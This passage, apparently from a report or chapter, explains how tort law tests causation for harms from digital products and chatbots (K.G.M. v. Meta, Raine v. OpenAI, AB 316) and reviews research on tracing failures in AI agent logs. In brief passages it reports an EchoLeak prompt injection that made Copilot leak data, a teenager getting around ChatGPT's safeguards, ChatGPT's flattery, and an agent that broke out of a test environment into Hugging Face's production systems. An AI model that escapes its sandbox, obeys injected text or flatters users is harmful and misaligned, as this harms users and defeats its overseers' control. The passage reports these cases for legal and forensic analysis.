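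Sharma and colleagues note that audits rarely use counterfactual measures of this kind, because the quantities involved are hard or impossible to obtain. People who claim to have been harmed may also differ from the people in the experiments. Stray and colleagues followed adults for six months, whereas the woman who won the case against Meta and Google started using YouTube at age six.

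## How tort law tests causation and limits it

The experiments on X can show how a feed changes opinions on average, but not whether it changed one person's mind. A court still has to decide for or against the plaintiff (the person suing). The lawsuits in this section are mainly negligence claims, in which the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, acted carelessly and so caused them harm.

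Courts examine causation in two stages, and a defendant who wins at either one owes nothing. They first ask whether the careless conduct contributed to the harm at all, which is called cause in fact. They then ask whether the defendant should be held liable for that harm, even if it was remote or surprising, which is called proximate cause.

A plaintiff need only show that the defendant's conduct was more likely than not a cause of the harm, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), one of the state's standard jury instructions. If the probabilities are evenly balanced, the judge must direct a verdict for the defendant.

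### Why California changed its test

California judges could once choose between two jury instructions on causation. In *Mitchell v. Gonzales*, Lucas (1991) explained why the state's Supreme Court rejected the one that used the term "proximate cause" and contained the but-for test. Damechie Mitchell, a 12-year-old who could not swim, had gone to a lake with a friend's family. The friend, who was 14 and twice his weight, pushed him into deep water on a paddleboard and admitted rocking it before it tipped over. Damechie drowned. The jury found that the friend's family was negligent but that its negligence was not a proximate cause of the death.

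Lucas concluded that the instruction had probably misled the jurors. In a study of 14 jury instructions, lay people misunderstood this one the most, and in one experiment 23% of them took "proximate cause" to mean something like "approximate cause" or "estimated cause". Jurors who understood the grammar might still look for whatever came closest to the harm in time or place. That mistake would be easy to make about an AI agent. In the loan case, the default comes a year after the advice, and both the loan and the slump also come after it.

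Since *Mitchell*, California juries have had to decide whether the conduct was a **substantial factor** in causing the harm. Instruction 430 defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and it must be more than remote or trivial. It does not have to be the only cause. An optional last sentence in the instruction adds the but-for test, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

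The two tests give the same answer in most cases. Courts adopted the substantial factor test partly to help plaintiffs in cases of overdetermination, but some defendants have tried to use the word "substantial" against plaintiffs. They admit that the harm would not have happened without their conduct, but argue that their conduct was too minor a cause to count. The state's Supreme Court has rejected this argument, holding that even a very minor force is a substantial factor if it actually causes harm, unless its role is only "infinitesimal" or "theoretical." So the assistant's developer could not avoid liability by showing that the user's other decisions that year mattered more than one conversation.

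The courts have declined to define "substantial" further, so jurors can rely on their own judgements about what is normal without having to write them down. Halpern and Hitchcock build judgements of this kind into their definition of a cause.

### Turning a risk into a probability

Suppose the loan case goes to trial and the jury hears only about the two risks, 0.6 for users who quit and 0.1 for users who stay. Of every 60 users who quit and default, 10 would have defaulted anyway. The probability that quitting made the difference for this user is therefore

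(0.6 − 0.1) / 0.6 = 0.83

This is the **probability of causation**. It equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, the risk with the conduct divided by the risk without it. It exceeds 50% when the relative risk exceeds 2, so lawyers sometimes speak of a "doubling of the risk". The relative risk here is 6, which gives 83%, well above the 50% needed for "more likely than not". If the two risks come from a fair comparison, 83% is also the lower end of the range that a trial of the loan case would leave open.

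The figure describes a user about whom the jury knows nothing else, and it changes as evidence comes in.

| What else the jury knows | Risk if the user quits | Risk if the user stays | Probability that quitting made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.1 | 83% |
| The user never took the loan | 0.2 | 0 | 100% |
| The user took the loan | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| The industry slumped | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
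| Both the loan and the slump happened | 1 | 1 | 0% |

If the developer proves the slump and nobody mentions the loan, the probabilities are exactly balanced and the judge must decide for the developer. If the loan is also revealed, the advice fails the but-for test altogether, even though neither fact concerns the quality of the advice.

The 50% threshold settles individual disputes, but it also gives developers poor incentives, because across many cases they pay far too little when the probability of causation is below 50% and too much when it is above. Suppose an assistant raises the rate of some harm from 10 to 19 users in every 1,000. The probability that it caused any one user's harm is 9/19, or 47%, so if statistics are the only evidence, all 19 users lose, although the assistant harmed nine of them. If it raises the rate to 21, the probability is 11/21, or 52%, and all 21 win, although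 it harmed only 11. A developer whose product raises the rate of a common harm by 90% might therefore never pay anything.

### When several causes were enough

Courts recognised long ago that the but-for test fails when two forces are each sufficient to cause the harm, as when lightning and an arsonist's match each start a fire that would have burned down the same forest. In these cases, California judges leave out the last sentence of jury instruction 430, which states the but-for test. Otherwise, two careless people could each avoid liability by arguing that the other would have caused the harm anyway.

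The loan case doesn't quite fit this description, because no event in it was sufficient by itself. But in *Major v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2017), a case about carcinogens in cigarettes, a California appeal court extended the exception to cases with more than two causes, "partial combinations of which are sufficient to cause the harm". The loan case fits that wording, because the resignation was enough when combined with either the loan or the slump. A judge who followed *Major* would not give the jury the but-for sentence, and the jury could find that the advice was a substantial factor. This reasoning is close to the NESS test described earlier.

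The developer could cite *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), in which a driver blamed a defect in her car for her broken ankles, and the manufacturer argued that the crash was violent enough to have broken them anyway. The California Supreme Court held that a defect is not a substantial factor if the same injury would have happened without it. The developer could likewise argue that the loan and the slump would have caused the same harm without the advice. It could also cite *Viner v. Sweet* (2003), which concerned advice itself. Clients blamed a lawyer's negligence for a bad business deal, and the same court required them to meet the but-for test.

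The user's lawyer could try to distinguish both cases. In *Soule*, if the manufacturer was right, the crash was enough to cause the injury by itself, and the defect was not a necessary part of any sufficient combination of causes. In the loan case, adding the resignation to either the loan or the slump could be enough to cause the default. This argument seems logically stronger, though a court might prefer the simpler point that the user would have defaulted anyway.

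Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a negligent defendant whose conduct (here, the advice) was a substantial factor in the harm remains responsible even if another person, condition or event was also a substantial factor. When several people cause a single, indivisible harm, each of them can be liable for all of it.

Fault still affects who pays in the end. Suppose the user loses $30,000, and the jury assigns 50% of the fault to the bank, 30% to the developer and 20% to the user. The award falls by the user's share, to $24,000. Because this is a financial loss, California law lets the user collect the whole $24,000 from either company, which can then claim part of it back from the other. The slump gets no share, because nobody was at fault for it. Courts therefore have a firm rule for which contributors to count, which the Shapley value does not provide.

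### When nobody can identify the source

Sometimes the plaintiff can prove that someone's carelessness caused the harm but not whose. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, who was hit in the eye by shot from one of the guns but could not tell which. The California Supreme Court held each hunter liable unless he could prove that the shot was not his. Without that rule, the victim would have lost against both, because each hunter was only 50% likely to have fired the shot that hit him.

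*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) involved a larger group of possible defendants. About 200 companies had made DES, a drug prescribed to pregnant women, and some of the daughters developed cancer many years later. Few could find out which company had made their mother's pills. The court allowed them to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug, with each company paying in proportion to its market share unless it could show that it had not made the pills the mother took. A company with 10% of sales pays about 10% of each award. That is almost certainly wrong for any particular daughter, but over many cases each company pays for roughly the harm it caused. Training signals for AI agents can likewise be wrong in individual cases but roughly right over many.

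Neither rule transfers easily to AI assistants. Suppose a user asked three assistants about quitting, one assistant's answer determined what the user did, and the conversations are gone. *Summers* would help only if all three had given careless advice. *Sindell* depended on the fact that the companies made the same drug from the same formula, but two assistants can give opposite answers to the same question.

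California's rule for asbestos addresses long delays more directly. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims* (2025), plaintiffs can establish causation by showing, through expert testimony, a reasonable medical probability that exposure to a defendant's fibres was a substantial factor contributing to their *risk* of cancer. They do not have to show that those fibres started the cancer. The courts adopted this rule mainly because the disease takes many years to appear and workers often breathed fibres from several sources that nobody can now tell apart.

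Under such a rule, the advice in the loan case would count as a cause because it raised the risk from 0.1 to 0.6, whatever effect the loan and the slump had later. But judges may give the instruction only in cases of asbestos disease, and a court or legislature would have to extend it to AI agents. Asbestos also leaves physical traces, and researchers have studied its effects for decades. No comparable body of evidence exists for career advice.

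### How far responsibility reaches

Almost any event has an endless list of causes in fact. The user would not have defaulted if the bank had never opened, or if the user's parents had never met. Proximate cause narrows this list, and the California courts openly describe it as a question of policy. Proximate cause rests mainly on three ideas.

- **Foreseeability:** a defendant is usually liable only for the general kind of harm that a reasonable person could have anticipated. The exact sequence of events does not have to be predictable.
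- **Scope of the risk:** the harm should come from the danger that made the conduct careless. Giving a child a loaded gun is careless because the child might shoot someone. If the child drops it and breaks a toe, the harm is real, but it has nothing to do with the gun being loaded.
- **Intervening acts:** something that happens between the conduct and the harm can relieve the defendant of responsibility if it was independent and extraordinary enough. A foreseeable act by someone else usually does not.

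In the loan case, advice to give up a salary is careless mainly because the user may run out of money, and default is that kind of harm. If the user had moved to a cheaper town and a tree had fallen on them there, the advice would still be a cause in fact, but no court would make the developer pay. The loan and the slump both came between the advice and the default, but they were foreseeable, since people without salaries often borrow and industries often slump. The developer's best argument is that the bank's decision to lend without checking for an income was so reckless that nobody should have to plan for it.

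The user's own decision to resign also came between the advice and the harm. It would be strange to excuse an adviser for that reason, since the purpose of advice is to get the user to decide. The user's choice is a better reason to reduce the award than to deny it. Before causation is considered, the user would also have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, which courts are reluctant to find when the only loss is money.

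*Modisette v. Apple* (2018) shows how a technology company can win at this stage. A driver using Apple's video-calling app FaceTime crashed into a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. Apple had patented a way to lock the app for people who were driving, and her family argued that it should have done so. The California appeal court ended the case before trial because it found the connection between the phone's design and the crash too remote.

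For AI agents, foreseeability will depend heavily on how generally a court describes the harm. An agent may reach a bad outcome by a route that no engineer imagined. Almost any such accident is unforeseeable if the court describes it in detail, but "the agent spent money it should not have spent" is one of the first things a careful developer would consider. No level of detail is neutral, so the two sides will argue over the description much as the lawyer and the developer argued over which variables to put in the causal model.

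### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

The California case against Meta and YouTube is the fullest recent test of these rules on a digital product. The plaintiff appears in court papers as K.G.M., and her lawyers called her Kaley.

Her lawyers first had to establish general causation, meaning that the platforms can cause such harm. The defendants asked the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to exclude all eleven of the plaintiffs' experts on this point. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), Kuhl relied on an earlier decision about a railway worker who died of lymphoma after years of exposure to diesel exhaust. No study had linked diesel exhaust to that cancer, but the appeal court let an expert infer a link from other evidence. It reasoned that population studies find associations, and that inferring causation from them takes informed judgement. A judge should exclude only clearly unreliable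 opinions and let the jury weigh the rest.

That standard still excludes some experts. In a case about diabetes drugs, one expert relied on a single trial, admitted that its finding could be due to chance, and ignored later studies that found no association. The courts rejected that expert. Bronstad (2025) reported in *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs’ Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* that Kuhl allowed ten of the eleven experts to testify. She ruled only that their methods were sound enough for a jury to hear, not that they were right.

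**Design and content.** Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers therefore blamed design features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. Meta replied that endless scrolling had only led her to content, so any harm came from the content. Kuhl refused to end the case on that ground in *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2025). She reasoned that a feature that draws someone into compulsive viewing can be a substantial factor in the harm even if the content is also harmful, and she left the jury to decide what had caused the harm.

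Suppose upsetting posts harm a teenager only if she sees hundreds of them, and she sees that many only because the feed never ends. Removing either the posts or the endless feed would prevent the harm, so both pass the but-for test, and no experiment could divide the harm between them. The law assigns it to the design because Section 230 rules out assigning it to the posts. According to Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, the jurors had to disregard the content of posts and videos. They could do so when assigning blame, but hardly when judging the feed's effects, which depend on what it shows.

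Meta built its defence on the but-for test. Courthouse News' *Landmark social media addiction trial heads to jury* reported that its lawyer asked the jury, "If you took Instagram away, would anything be different?" Kaley's father had left when she was three, her sister had been in hospital with an eating disorder, and she and her mother fought constantly. Meta argued that these troubles explained her anxiety and depression, and that Instagram had been an outlet.

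YouTube's lawyer said that Kaley's use of the platform had peaked when she was eight and had dwindled before features such as autoplay existed. By the company's figures, she had spent an average of about a minute a day on Shorts, its endlessly scrolling feed of short videos.

Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, used the family history to support her case. He argued that the companies had gone after vulnerable children, like lions looking for the weaker gazelles. On this account, her troubles at home were part of the reason the apps could harm her. He also pointed to an emergency-room record in which she had reported suicidal thoughts because her mother had taken her phone away. That record is consistent with addiction, but also with a distressed teenager losing one of her few comforts.

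Meta said that none of Kaley's therapists had identified social media as "the cause". Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta faces tough test as Calif. social media addiction trial reaches midpoint*, reported testimony from one of them, Alison Pratt, who had never diagnosed an addiction to social media but believed that social media had contributed to Kaley's anxiety and depression. Meta's statement and Pratt's belief can both be true, but only Pratt's belief bears on the legal test. Kuhl told the jury that a defendant could not avoid responsibility just because something else was also a substantial factor, which is the rule in instruction 431.

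Under instruction 430, the but-for test is whether Kaley would have suffered the *same* harm without Instagram. If she would have been anxious anyway, but less so, then Instagram caused the additional anxiety. Meta's spokesperson said that the jury only had to decide whether her struggles would have existed without Instagram, which isn't quite the but-for test either.

The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days before finding against Meta and Google in March 2026. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), half of the $6 million award was compensation and half was punitive damages. Meta's 70% share comes to $4.2 million.

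In June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of "substantial evidence" that Meta's design features had harmed Kaley "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". She reached a similar conclusion about YouTube. Meta has said it expects to win its appeal on Section 230 and free speech grounds. If it does, the verdict could be overturned without any court deciding that the jury was wrong about causation.

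### What verdicts and settlements establish

The verdict means that jurors who heard weeks of evidence thought it more likely than not that careless design had contributed to one woman's illness. Their finding carries weight because they had also heard the best alternative explanations that two very rich companies could offer. But it leaves room for a lot of doubt, because a juror who put the probability at 55% should vote the same way as one who put it at 99%, and a California civil verdict needs only nine of the twelve jurors.

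In the June ruling, Kuhl considered whether there was enough evidence to support the verdict, and did not independently confirm the jury's answer. A case can contain enough evidence to support either side. The 70/30 split divides the award between two defendants. It does not mean that Instagram caused 70% of Kaley's depression, and the jury never had to estimate how ill she would have been without either app. Other juries can disagree about other users, and the verdict adds no data to the scientific dispute about teenagers in general.

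Settlements establish even less about causation. In May 2026, Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled with the Breathitt County school district in Kentucky, which blamed them for a mental health crisis that had drained its resources. According to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* (2026), Meta agreed to pay $9 million, Snap and TikTok $8 million each, and YouTube just over $2 million. The district had asked for more than $60 million.

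The companies paid $27 million to avoid legal fees, embarrassing testimony and a precedent for more than 1,300 similar lawsuits, as well as the risk of losing $60 million. The district got more than its annual budget of $25 million without the risk of a trial. The settlement therefore doesn't imply that the companies had a 45% chance of losing. YouTube's small payment may mean that the evidence against it was weaker, or only that it bargained harder. The public evidence on causation was thin. The superintendent estimated that social media took up about 20% of his working time. The district could claim that time as a cost, but the estimate doesn't show how much of it the apps' design caused.

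The next case in Los Angeles produced no verdict either. Two teenagers blamed several platforms for their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. The last defendant agreed to settle in November, partway through jury selection, according to Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026). Companies have good reason to settle the cases they are most likely to lose, so the few cases that reach a jury may not be typical.

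### Lawsuits over chatbots

A chatbot writes its own words, so its maker can't as easily blame users for the content. The causal questions are otherwise similar, and the best-known cases involve a suicide. Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that ended a defendant's responsibility, with exceptions, such as for hospitals and others with a duty to prevent it.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued over the death of her teenage son, Sewell, who had become attached to a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. Goldman describes the order in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. The judge held that the company had created a foreseeable risk of harm by releasing the app, and that the app could count as a product for claims about its defects, such as the lack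 of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She also let claims proceed against Google, where the technology had originated.

At that stage, a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The judge therefore decided only that the mother's account could amount to causation if proven, not whether the chatbot had caused the death. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the question. At that point, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a user's death.

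The claim that the company should have warned users rested on the mother's statement that she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known the dangers. Kaley's mother similarly said she "would have never given K.G.M. a phone". Nobody could test either statement. A grieving or angry parent may sincerely believe such a statement, but many parents have heard warnings about phones and bought them anyway.

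*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had misused it by getting around its safeguards.

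These arguments belong to different stages of the analysis. The earlier suicidal thoughts support a but-for defence, but under instruction 431 a second cause is not an excuse by itself. Vulnerable users may also be the people a careless reply is most likely to harm. The referrals are evidence that the system sometimes responded well, but a court would have to consider the combined effect of all the conversations. Misuse matters most if it was unforeseeable, but a teenager's attempts to get around a safeguard are fairly easy to foresee.

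The comparison is as uncertain here as in the loan case. Without any chatbot, Adam might have been lonelier, or might have talked to someone who could help. With a chatbot that ended such conversations and alerted a person, the outcome might have been different again. Because the claim is about careless design, the relevant alternative is a carefully designed chatbot, but the two sides would disagree about what it would have done.

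### New rules on proof

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard a much simpler case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that customers could claim a bereavement discount after their flight. The passenger relied on this and paid too much. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Causation was easy to establish because only one step separated the false statement from the loss.

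California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has since ruled out that kind of defence. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. In the loan case, the developer could not treat the assistant's advice as an intervening act by someone else. But the law leaves every other argument about causation open, so the developer could still say that the default was unforeseeable, that it would have happened anyway, or that the bank and the user were more at fault. The law also does not help a plaintiff prove what the agent's actions led to.

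The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it covers software, including AI systems. Injured people do not have to prove carelessness, but they still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. The directive helps them with presumptions, which a court accepts unless the company disproves them:

- If the company fails to hand over relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective.
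- If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that what is presumed is likely.

The first of these counts missing evidence against the company that should have produced it. This addresses a weakness in the rule that Triantafyllou and colleagues call Blackstone consistency, under which a company could benefit from keeping poor records. The third may matter most for AI agents, because few claimants could reconstruct how a model reached its answer.

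None of this would help the user in the loan case, because the directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss. The directive would cover a claim like Kaley's if she could show a defect. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have created a presumption of causation for fault-based claims, which could have included claims for financial loss, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

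### The case against easier proof

Every presumption in favour of claimants will sometimes make a company pay for harm it did not cause. R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* argues that causation "should be a major limit" on claims about design, because mental illness rarely has a single source and showing that a feature is worrying does not prove that it injured a particular person. The institute, a think tank that favours free markets, wants plaintiffs to identify a specific design choice, a foreseeable risk, a reasonable precaution and the link between them.

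It also warns that a company facing uncertain liability might stop its AI system from discussing sensitive subjects at all, because nearly everything the system does reflects some design decision. Large companies can afford years of litigation, while small ones may have to withdraw useful features. Goldman objects that the line between an app's defects and its ideas is "illusory", because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does.

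These objections are serious, but they are stronger against some rules than others. An assistant that asks about a user's savings before recommending a resignation, for example, has not censored anything. Requiring strict proof also puts plaintiffs at a disadvantage, because the companies usually hold the records that plaintiffs would need.

In the loan case, 100 users quit, and 60 of them default. The advice caused 50 of those defaults. Suppose the advice was careless, each default costs the same, and the developer pays every award.

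| Rule | Users who win | Total paid, in defaults |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test, with all the facts of each case | 50 | 50 |
| But-for test, with only the two risks | 60 | 60 |
| Exception for multiple sufficient causes, with all the facts | 60 | 60 |
| Payment in proportion to the probability of causation | 60, for 83% of their loss | 50 |

On these figures, the strict but-for test makes the developer pay for exactly the harm its advice added, which is a reason to keep the test. But ten users get no compensation, even though two careless companies may have contributed to their losses, and courts will seldom have the facts the test requires.

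Proportional payment produces the correct total damages using only the two risks. It would also remove the sharp cutoff at 50%, since a developer whose product raised a harm from 10 to 19 users in every 1,000 would pay 47% of each loss instead of nothing. California courts accepted a similar approach in *Sindell*, where the companies had certainly caused the harm between them and only their shares were in doubt. In the loan case, the doubt is about whether the advice harmed the user at all, and a user who could prove causation beyond any doubt might reasonably object to an award 17% below the full loss.

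## Investigating an incident after the fact

When an AI agent fails, the evidence usually starts with a log of what the agent did, which can be far too long for a person to read. Researchers are therefore trying to automate failure attribution, which means identifying which agent made the decisive mistake in a failed run and at which step.

### Finding the decisive step

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) set out the task and built Who&When, a benchmark of 184 logs in which a team of language-model agents failed to answer a difficult question. In 126 of the logs, a program had assembled the team for that question. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents.

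Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they named the agent most responsible, the step where it went wrong and the reason, and noted whether they were sure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and discussed those until all three agreed. Each expert then checked another's work. The labelling took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. The experts relied on their own judgement and did not rerun the tasks with the mistake corrected.

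Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for a language model to do the same job:

- **Whole log:** the model reads everything, then names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Halving:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then divides that half again, until one step remains.

The table shows how often GPT-4o gave the same answer as the experts when it did not know the correct answer to the original question.

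| Method | Agent, assembled teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, assembled teams | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Halving | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

Reading the whole log identified the responsible agent most often but the responsible step least often. For the assembled teams, whose logs have at most ten steps, no method found the step more often than random guessing. Accuracy on steps fell to nearly zero for the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

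Across the Magentic-One logs as a whole, all three methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. That result could help a developer decide which agent to improve, but it would not help a reviewer investigate a single failure.

### Newer methods and current scores

One reason for the low scores is that the Who&When logs record what each agent wrote but not everything it was shown. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the cases. The paper's benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs with each agent's full input, and the software needed to rerun them. A model that could search the log found the right step 30% of the time when given full records and the correct answer to the task, compared with 17% when given only the agents' outputs. Letting it rerun parts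 of the task to test candidate steps raised this to 33%, although replay has the limits described earlier.

Early mistakes were especially hard to find in the Magentic-One runs. Accuracy was 8% when the decisive step came in the first third of the run and 52% when it came in the last third. An early mistake, such as dividing up the task badly, may have no visible effect until much later.

Many of the errors in a log are only consequences of an earlier one. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for separating the original error from its consequences. The method starts at the step where the failure became visible and works backwards through the steps that supplied its information. It then works forwards, noting where an error entered, spread or was corrected, and looks separately for loops in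 which agents repeated themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and a language model judges which correction would have rescued the run. The method does not test that judgment by rerunning anything.

A third approach is to train a smaller network specifically for attribution. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores of this group, but on a different benchmark, TracerTraj. The table gives recent results. On Who&When and TraceElephant, the methods did not have the correct answer to the task.

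| Method | Benchmark | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-propagation modelling | Who&When, Magentic-One logs | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Error-propagation modelling | Who&When, assembled teams | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Searching full records | TraceElephant | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| Searching full records, with reruns | TraceElephant | 60.6% | 27.6% |
| ASCon | TracerTraj | 81.0% | 63.3% |

These logs are short compared with those of current agents. The median log in the assembled-team part of Who&When has 2,400 tokens. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected logs of 50 failures, with a median length of 286,000 tokens. They found that a model tends to settle on a plausible explanation and leave much of the log unread. To counter this, they ask the model three more times to challenge its answer and look for evidence it has not examined.

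On the long logs, this raised Claude Opus 4.8's F1 score for identifying the type of fault from 0.471 to 0.608, on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking the model only to reconsider raised it to 0.479. For GPT-5.5, both kinds of prompt raised the score from 0.356 to 0.569. The extra questions made results worse on short logs, where there was little left to read. GPT-5.5's score on Who&When fell from 0.516 to 0.437, apparently because they led it to change correct answers.

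Real investigations can involve even more material. In 2026, an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Raj and colleagues note that investigators had to analyse more than 70,000 messages and files, and that each pass turned up evidence that earlier ones had missed.

### Two definitions of "decisive"

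Part of the disagreement about which step was decisive comes from the definition. In Who&When, it is the earliest mistake whose correction would have rescued the run:

t* = min {t : correcting the mistake at step t leads to success}

In TraceElephant, it is the earliest point at which failure became inevitable:

t* = min {t : every feasible continuation after step t leads to failure}

Suppose that a team of four agents has to find the year a bridge opened.

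| Step | Agent | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks the search agent for the year |
| 2 | Search agent | Finds the right page but reports 1931, when construction began |
| 3 | Checker | Should compare the answer with the page, but approves it without looking |
| 4 | Writer | Cannot open web pages, so submits 1931 |

Correcting step 2 would have made the run succeed, so the search agent is at fault under Who&When's definition. But the run could still have succeeded after step 2, because the checker was supposed to catch such errors. Failure became inevitable at step 3, so the checker is at fault under TraceElephant's definition. The developer would probably want to fix both agents, but a program that names the checker will be marked correct on the TraceElephant benchmark and incorrect on Who&When.

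Both definitions also depend on judgements about what each agent should have done. The planner could have prevented the failure by asking for two independent sources, but step 1 is decisive only if we call that omission a mistake. The writer might have guessed the right year, so failure was inevitable at step 3 only if we don't count lucky guesses as feasible.

The first definition has the same weakness as the but-for test. Suppose the writer also swapped two digits, so that any year it received would have come out wrong. If only the search agent's mistake or only the writer's were corrected, the run would still have failed, so neither mistake is decisive. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the later steps are also corrected, but then the first mistake tends to get the blame however many others follow.

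In the loan case, correcting any single event while the others stay as they were doesn't prevent the default, so no event meets the first definition. The loan meets the second, because default was certain once the user had both quit and borrowed. If the slump had come before the loan, the slump would meet it instead. Like the TD errors, the second definition's result depends on the order of events.

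### What to look for in an incident

A failed run has a known task, a clear end and usually a log. An incident investigator may start with only a harmed person and a suspicion. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, offer a framework for deciding what to look for. It divides possible causes into three groups:

- **System factors** are part of the agent wherever people use it. They include training data, training methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the code that connects the model to its tools.
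- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular situation, such as an ambiguous request, a broken tool, or a web page containing malicious instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry that action out. The term describes behaviour and does not assume that the agent thinks like a person.

One incident can involve all three. In the loan case, if the user mentioned having just signed for a loan and the assistant didn't take that into account, that would be a cognitive error. The assistant's lack of access to the user's bank records is a contextual factor. A system factor might be training that rewarded encouraging answers. OpenAI suspected that such training contributed to ChatGPT's excessive flattery in 2025, which the next section covers.

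Each group requires different records.

| Suspected cause | Records that help to test it |
|---|---|
| System factor | System prompt, logs from the connecting code, technical documentation, history of changes |
| Contextual factor | User's messages, web pages and other outside information, details of each tool and its errors |
| Cognitive error | The model's written reasoning, its responses and its actions |

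The records in the last row and timestamps also help with the other two groups. The model's written reasoning is therefore especially valuable, but it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed this flaw, known as EchoLeak. Ezell and colleagues point out that outsiders still could not tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a request from the user, or had recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. In the first case, untrusted text should be marked more clearly, while the second suggests a problem with the model's training.

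Records also have to be kept until somebody needs them. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. The user in the loan case defaults after a year, by which time a log kept for 30 days would have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when agents help with financial decisions or use people's accounts, but these logs contain private information that users may want deleted.

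The framework is more useful for generating explanations than for choosing between them. It also focuses on the agent, so it has no obvious way to account for an employer that cut its safety staff or a manager who ignored complaints.

### What an investigator can reach

Even if the records exist, the investigator may not be allowed to see them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. Its example is a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction.

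| Access | Typical investigator | Evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The company that made the model | The model's internal parameters, training data and training records | A detailed causal account, which others with access can reproduce |
| Grey-box | The firm that used the model | Logs, prompts, stored documents and tool calls | A partial reconstruction and a probable cause |
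| Black-box | A regulator or outside expert | Inputs, outputs and timing | Conclusions about behaviour, with low confidence |

Somebody may have tampered with the model's training data, planted a false document in the firm's files or hidden instructions in a message. The firm can search its files but can't inspect the training data, while the model's maker can inspect that data but may not have the files. A regulator who sees only the assistant's answers may be unable to rule out any of these explanations, so three competent investigators can reach different conclusions about the same event.

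Investigators should first collect the evidence that disappears fastest. The model's intermediate calculations are lost almost immediately, and the exact text it was reading may not last much longer. For an investigator with only black-box access, the company may have changed the system before anyone tests it, a problem that outside auditors of social media feeds also face.

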